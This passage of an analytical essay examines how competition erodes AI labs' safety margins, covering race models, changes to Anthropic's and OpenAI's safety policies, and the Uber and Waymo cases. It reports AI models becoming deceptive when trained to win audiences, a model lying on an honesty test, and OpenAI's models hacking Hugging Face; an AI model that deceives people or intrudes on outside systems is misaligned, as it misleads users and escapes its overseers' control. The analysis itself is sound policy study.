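| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% |

At S = 1 the lab considers the AI too dangerous to build. With more safety work, it builds one and then a stronger one, so the danger rises. Once the lab reaches the technical limit, it can't build a stronger AI, so further safety work makes the world safer. With k = 0 and no limit, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 37 percent however much safety work anyone did.

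The offset is exact because of the formula chosen for the risk, and the post takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. One commenter objected that AI developers show little restraint, in which case they are already at the limit and safety work is purely good. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that safety research may help most when companies are not safety-conscious. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence of at least some restraint. They also show how compensation could happen without recklessness, because the company resumed training its most capable models once it had better safeguards.

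Policy can also shift the balance between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a similar division of spending between the two to study how the price of computing power affects what labs spend on safety.

### Drift without a decision

In all these models, somebody decides how large the margin should be. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how a margin can disappear without anyone deciding that it should.

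Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and loss of control over the hazard. People constantly vary how they do a job. Managers encourage variations that save money, and staff prefer those that save effort. Both pressures move the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards an accident.

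Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Management had moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and the crew were working under time pressure. People in separate departments had each made a reasonable saving, but none could see how the savings combined.

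Backup safeguards can hide the drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time, so all three fail together one time in a million. If staff let two of them lapse, the chance of total failure rises to 1 in 100, but nothing visible happens as long as the third one works. The corridor robot's margin could also shrink unnoticed, because cutting the first 20 centimetres raises the violation rate only to 0.1 percent. By the time further cuts make violations common, the operator has concluded from the earlier ones that trimming is harmless.

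Rasmussen doubted that a wider margin would fix this, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up. Safety campaigns help, but they have to continue for as long as the cost pressure does. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, which he argued may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably.

Rasmussen worked backwards from accidents, which weakens the evidence. Companies that trimmed their margins for decades without incident don't appear in accident reports, so his account explains how drift happens, but we can't use it to predict how often or how fast. The cases also include Chernobyl, a Soviet state plant with no commercial rivals. Pressure to save money or effort is apparently enough to cause drift, so a lab with no competitors could drift too.

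### Does safety slow a lab, and do customers care?

*To regulate or not* (2019), an early race model, assumes that careful developers spend more, move more slowly and gain only a lower risk to themselves. The two-lab game makes similar assumptions, and changing any one of them enough reverses the game's prediction.

In the game, a lab does better to keep the margin if dropping it would win less than 3 percentage points of market share. Some safeguards probably meet that condition already. Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1 percent to computation, and human judges preferred the small InstructGPT model to a much larger one without the same training. But waiting periods and pauses delay a lab directly, so competition should weaken them sooner than it weakens filters that add little computation.

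Customers can also reverse the result if they punish carelessness. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety may be found out, and its products then earn nothing. When this risk is added to the two-lab game and the chance of exposure is above 14 percent, a lab does better to keep its margin whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps its own margin, 12 percent is enough.

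This works best for failures that hurt the customer. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it gains little from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Customers can also push labs to be less cautious by leaving those whose models refuse too many harmless requests.

### Can rivals see each other's margins?

The labs in the game choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. Suppose instead that they choose every quarter and value the next quarter's earnings at 90 percent of the current quarter's. Each keeps its margin until it sees the other drop its margin, then drops its own for good. A lab that drops its margin first earns 57 a quarter until its rival responds, and 47 after that. It does worse than if it had kept its margin if the rival responds within three quarters, but better if the response takes four.

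In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar effect in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is moderate, both firms can keep to a safe pace only if the lag between building a capability and deploying it publicly is short enough. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival finds out.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information increases the danger. In their model, each team chooses only once, so it can use what it learns only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use information to detect cheating. The kind of information matters too, since a lab can judge how close the race is by seeing a rival's capability, but whether an agreement is holding by seeing the rival's margin.

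People may also simply copy a careless rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain, and it wasn't statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The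 experiment suggests that visible carelessness can spread, but it is only weak evidence about labs, because the players weren't running companies and their setbacks hurt nobody else.

### When an accident hits everyone

Labs don't become careful just because an accident at one also harms the other. If each accident in the two-lab game also reduces the other lab's payoff by 30, both labs get 44 when both drop their margins, but a lab still gains 7 by dropping its own, because its choice doesn't change the harm it suffers from its rival's accidents. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that, in the race to build AGI, a catastrophe that hurts leader and follower equally cancels out when each compares racing with waiting.

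That holds only if a lab's restraint doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. Suppose an accident at either lab wipes out both labs' earnings, and each careless lab adds an independent chance of an accident.

| Chance of an accident per careless lab | Rival keeps its margin: keep or drop | Rival drops its margin: keep or drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 or 54 | 36 or 40.5 |
| 18% | 50 or 49.2 | 32.8 or 33.6 |
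| 25% | 50 or 45 | 30 or 28.1 |

Both labs drop their margins at 10 percent and keep them at 25 percent, even without an agreement. Between about 17 and 20 percent, each lab does best by copying the other, so they can end up both keeping their margins or both dropping them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The bad outcome is much easier to escape than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that is confident its rival will keep its margin has no reason to drop its own.

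Fudenberg and Koh prove that their model has the same three ranges. Low risk leads to racing, moderate risk allows either racing or a safe pace, and high risk rules out permanent racing. Faster progress in safety research favours the safe pace, because firms then give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. Firms that stay within it use all of that progress to increase capability and face no added risk, so risk compensation isn't always harmful.

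*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, calculates when a race with one winner stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let W be the gain from winning and D the loss from a catastrophe. If the rival holds back, building the AI has a negative expected value once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent.

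These thresholds apply to each lab's estimate of the probability, and nobody knows the true value. In the two-lab game, a lab that estimates 10 percent will drop its margin even if its rival estimates 25 percent and would have kept its own. Whether labs agree on the size of the risk may therefore matter as much as how large it is.

Labs can also move much too fast when they share a large risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. They take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1 percent chance. Making every lab spend a quarter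 of its computing on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the 75 percent chance only to 53.6 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the figures. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment by one firm slows the others. Restraint by a single lab therefore does more than the two-lab game suggests, but much less than a rule that binds every lab. In Gan's model, the race disappears if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, because no lab can then get ahead. Real labs would publish late and hold some results back, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released.

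## Protecting the margin under competitive pressure

Race models predict that a lab will cut its safety margin when rivals are close. Anyone can roughly check this by comparing the promises in a lab's past published policies with those in its current ones. Cases outside the labs are sometimes easier to interpret, because a single setting controls the margin and investigators can work out the effect of changing it.

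### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It repeated the promise in version 2.2, in May 2025. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop.

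Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and the stronger safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all labs do, so if one lab pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research or benefit the public. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

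The argument depends on how much risk the lab itself adds and how much riskier its rivals would become without it. Suppose four labs each create a 2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, about 8 percent in total. If one pauses, the total falls to about 6 percent. The pause makes the world less safe only if the other three together become more than 2 points riskier, perhaps because they lose the safety methods the fourth would have published. If the careful lab's own models add only half a point, an increase of more than half a point is enough. So the argument is strongest for a lab that is far safer than its rivals, though most labs probably believe this about themselves. It also assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down in response to a pause, but the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that they would, at least a little.

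### What the competitor clauses require

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its Appendix A contains three competitor clauses.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
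| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

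No clause requires a delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Competition puts the most pressure on a safety margin in that situation, and the 2023 pledge would have required a pause.

The clause about careful competitors is also hard to trigger because it depends on all of them. If Anthropic has four relevant rivals, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all four can is only 41 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, which is hard to get because labs keep many of their safeguards secret.

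If every lab adopted this clause, the result would resemble a stag hunt. Labs with strong safeguards would have to keep them if they could all see that the others had them too, but labs with weak safeguards would have no obligation to strengthen them. The clause can therefore help preserve strong safeguards across labs, but it does little to bring them about.

Anthropic describes the clauses as "necessarily high-level and limited" and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it decides that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish how its safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision and what it did to alert the public. Critics can use this record, but the requirement doesn't prevent Anthropic from going ahead with the model.

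### How critics and defenders read the change

Some defenders of the change thought the old promise had been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change on different grounds. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A test result that would halt the company gives everyone there a reason to doubt the test. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if the pressure was real, a softer rule could lead the company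 to measure capabilities more honestly. Having outsiders run the tests could do the same without giving up the limit.

Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of changes to labs' safety policies, thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told *TIME* that the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that labs would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate lost returns.

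GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, narrowly favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This seems the fairest reading, since the new policy probably describes what Anthropic would do more accurately but also commits it to less.

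### OpenAI's clause

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

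These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest, but two of them are weak in a crowded market. Suppose a careless rival creates a 10 percent chance of severe harm, and five other labs then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each lab can say its own change hardly matters, but together they raise the risk to 12.5 percent. A promise to stay more protective than the rival also ties the minimum to the least careful lab, so if that lab cuts its safeguards again, the others may follow.

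The April 2025 framework was still in force in June 2026. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after its models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. It still linked to the 2025 framework. In this case OpenAI applied its threshold, at considerable expense, instead of using the clause.

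### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of these changes. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors.

The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, choosing how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Four of the nine companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had not published a safety framework.

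The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it against the old and new policies. But it counts companies and doesn't measure how much more dangerous their models became. The reviewers also had to assume that official statements were true, and companies disclose little about some important safeguards, such as spending on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it isn't neutral. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised.

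OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, so Anthropic can't have started the trend toward weaker safety frameworks, although its change may have made later changes easier. The dates therefore only partly support one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Thresholds that give way near a release

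A lab can also keep its written limit and find a reason not to apply it. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, saying the rule didn't apply to coding models. The rate for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was 49 percent.

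That 1-point gap is too small to be a safety margin. Even on a test with 1,000 questions, scores near 50 percent have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from chance alone. To be confident of staying under the limit, which is itself generous, a developer would have to aim for about 47 percent.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having High hacking ability. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. No outside body could settle the disagreement before the release.

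In Google's case, the question was which model its safety tests covered. In the same month, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that Gemini 3 Pro's safety evaluations applied to the updated mode, then said it had done additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had been running on the new model.

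All three disputes are about whether a rule covered a particular model, and in each case the company about to release the model decided. The disputes don't prove that competition caused those decisions, because a lab without rivals would also prefer to avoid delays.

### One second in Uber's test cars

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, reported in 2019 that engineers had reduced a safety margin with a single setting.

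Uber's software often detected dangers that weren't there, and a car that brakes hard for every false alarm is unpleasant to ride in and risks being hit from behind. Engineers therefore made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, so that it could check the danger and the human operator had time to take over. At its speed of roughly 43 miles an hour, the car would cover about 19 metres in that second.

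The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. After the one-second delay, the car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

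The delay was one of several safety weaknesses. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so it wouldn't conflict with Uber's own system. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The remaining operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

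This is close to Rasmussen's account of drift. Each change had a reason, and each relied on some other protection to catch what it missed. The delay relied on an attentive operator, but Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed a lapse in attention. Uber was racing other companies to develop self-driving cars, but the documented reason for the delay was false alarms, so the case is better evidence of how a safety margin fails than of the effects of competition. After the crash, Uber removed the delay.

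### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has also made its cars less cautious. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that the cars had begun to drive more like local drivers, changing lanes more readily and hesitating less. Waymo said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. This is plausible, because a car that stops unexpectedly can also cause an accident, and some of the old safety margin may not have protected anyone.

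The safety record is good but doesn't settle whether the change was safe. Waymo's comparison, covering 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, showed around 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. A running total responds slowly to a change in driving style. Suppose 100 million of those miles came before the change and 27 million after it. If the change had doubled the rate of serious crashes, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 90 percent to 88 percent. Comparing crash rates on the same streets before and after each software update would be much more sensitive.

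In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 such incidents, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. None injured a child. Nobody has shown that the more assertive driving style caused the incidents, but violations without injuries can reveal a shrinking margin before a serious accident does.

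### An experiment on competition and honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou directly tested how competition affects AI models. They had two open models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model played the audience and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages. A second version of the training also used the audience's stated reasons. They instructed the writing models to stay truthful throughout.

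| Task | Gain from training | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

In the paper's main results, bad behaviour increased in nine out of ten combinations of model, task and type of harm.

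The training rewarded only winning, so the models were not penalised for breaking the instruction to be truthful. They came to break it wherever doing so won over the audience. A developer that also penalised false claims during training might get a different result, and most commercial developers do something similar.

The audience was simulated, and real customers may be better at noticing deception or may punish it later. The models were small, and another AI model judged most of the outputs, though El and Zou had people check a sample. The percentages are relative increases, so the 188.6 percent could be a rise from a low starting point. The experiment also included no rival companies. It shows that selection by an audience can make a model less honest without anyone intending it, which is different from an executive deciding to cut a margin.

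### Evidence that points the other way

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. Their support fits the race models well, because labs in a prisoner's dilemma all gain from a rule that binds everyone. Earlier in the year, the Future of Life Institute noted that labs' statements in favour of a possible pause depended on many companies in several countries stopping together, and that no lab had offered to go first.

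Unilateral restraint is harder to explain with the simple models. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI's pause in August was similar, but it followed an incident.

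A lab can have selfish reasons for such delays. Stolen model weights would help its competitors, and a lab with a lead has more room to be careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Even so, no clause required Anthropic's delay, which came nine months after the company had dropped its pledge, so a lab that weakens its written promises doesn't always act less cautiously.

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. Anthropic also pulls its rivals towards more powerful AI by leading the field, and Mowshowitz notes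 that it could set an example on safety from second place. Amodei accepts the tension but says the example is more powerful when the leader sets it. His evidence is anecdotal, but the idea would be easy to test by recording how soon other labs adopt a practice after one lab starts it.

### Telling erosion from learning

A smaller safety margin can also be the right response to better knowledge, as it was when American nuclear reactors got more accurate meters. So the best way to start assessing a reduction is to look at the reason given for it.

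| Reduction | Reason given | New evidence that the danger was smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power margin, 2000 | More accurate flow meters | Yes, measured at each plant |
| Uber's one-second delay | False alarms | No |
| Anthropic's sixfold buffer, 2024 | Testing was too immature to support a precise figure | No |
| Anthropic's protection against insiders, 2025 | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier through jailbreaks | An argument, with no new measurement |
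| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Rivals might not pause | No |

Anthropic's sixfold buffer was an engineering safety margin between current models and a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024, Anthropic removed the fixed number and asked staff to estimate informally how much a model's results would improve with further development. Anthropic was probably right that nobody could justify a factor of six. But in control engineering, greater uncertainty about the distance to a limit calls for a larger margin, and a lab can still keep a cautious number even if it can't calculate the right one.

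A change to a security standard just before a deadline also deserves more scrutiny than the same change a year earlier. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, and eight days later it put that standard into effect for a new model. The argument for the exclusion may still be sound, since the threat Anthropic had in mind involved many people getting past a model's safeguards rather than one employee stealing the model.

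The direction of a series of changes also matters. If a lab's margins were initially about right, new knowledge should loosen some and tighten others. The chance of five loosening changes in a row would then be 1 in 32. This test is weaker if the lab's margins were deliberately cautious at the start, because new knowledge would then mostly loosen them. The test also requires counting every change, including those that add protection, such as Anthropic's April 2026 decision to let its trustees request outside reviews.

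Some changes are hard to classify even when the company explains them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy clarified when automated research counts as dangerous. Suppose AI capability, measured in effective computing power, grows ninefold in a year but would have grown only threefold without AI's help. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold. But if growth was also ninefold the year before, Anthropic doesn't consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration rather than steady growth. This reasoning is coherent, but the same threshold also determines when two of the competitor clauses apply and when a heavily redacted risk report must go to outside reviewers, so the narrower reading delays those protections too.

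The most informative test of whether a smaller margin reflects real learning is whether the rate of violations and near misses after the change stays where the lab predicted. A lab can make this test possible by writing down its prediction before reducing the margin, along with the result that would make it restore the old one. Similarly, a reactor may have to reduce its power if its better meter fails.

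### Protections and how they fail

**Shared minimum rules** remove the advantage of cutting a margin, because every competitor has to keep it. They work only as well as the minimum they set, and current laws let companies decide much of that minimum themselves. Gallagher calls the document Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law significantly thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also a separate compliance document, says that the company's voluntary framework covers practices that go beyond the law. A company can weaken its voluntary commitments without breaking the rules, and a low legal minimum can even give it an excuse to do so.

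Gallagher proposes copying accounting instead, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to write good technical standards. Both can be right, since Gallagher also wants specialists to write the standards, as long as they don't work for the companies concerned.

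**Outside audits** catch a company that breaks its own rules, but a company with undemanding rules will pass. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, and specifies that the review doesn't judge the outcomes. An audit can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, so people inside the company had already been exposed to any problems the testers might find. The institute also found that some developers pay their testers, which gives the testers a reason to be lenient. Illinois now requires independent audits, which should help ensure that they take place.

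Published reasons make every reduction visible. Anthropic's policy ends with a list of changes since 2023, and most of the comparisons above would be much harder without it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each safety goal, which makes it difficult to rewrite a goal quietly after missing it. According to one entry, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

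However, a company can publish a reason and make the cut anyway, and a well-written reason can make a bad cut seem justified. Redactions weaken this protection further. Anthropic previously shared its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees instead, a change it explained by citing confidentiality and the company's growth. Most staff still see a lightly redacted version.

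Tracking near misses can reveal a shrinking safety margin before anyone gets hurt. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 1 percent of attacks. In 10,000 attacks, the first will fail about 100 times, the first two will fail together about once, and all three will almost certainly never fail together. If the second safeguard deteriorates until it misses 10 percent, the number of near misses in which the first two fail rises from about one to about ten, so the operator can see the problem before an attack gets past all three.

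To get these counts, the operator must keep checking what the second and third safeguards would have done, and staff must report failures that had no consequences. They will report fewer if each one delays a release or reflects badly on their team. The count can also rise because detection improved, so a manager who rewards a falling number may reward staff for not looking for failures. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and protects them from retaliation, which deals with part of this problem.

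**Separating roles** means the people who set a margin don't gain by cutting it. A safety team whose pay depends on the company's share price has much the same interest in a release as the sales team. A fixed salary and a veto would change that, but only if the executives who want the release can't overrule, reorganise or replace the team. The institute wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer.

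The structure can also change without an announcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July 2026 its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute. A company could help them check by publishing who has the authority to stop a release, whom that person reports to and how often they have used that authority.
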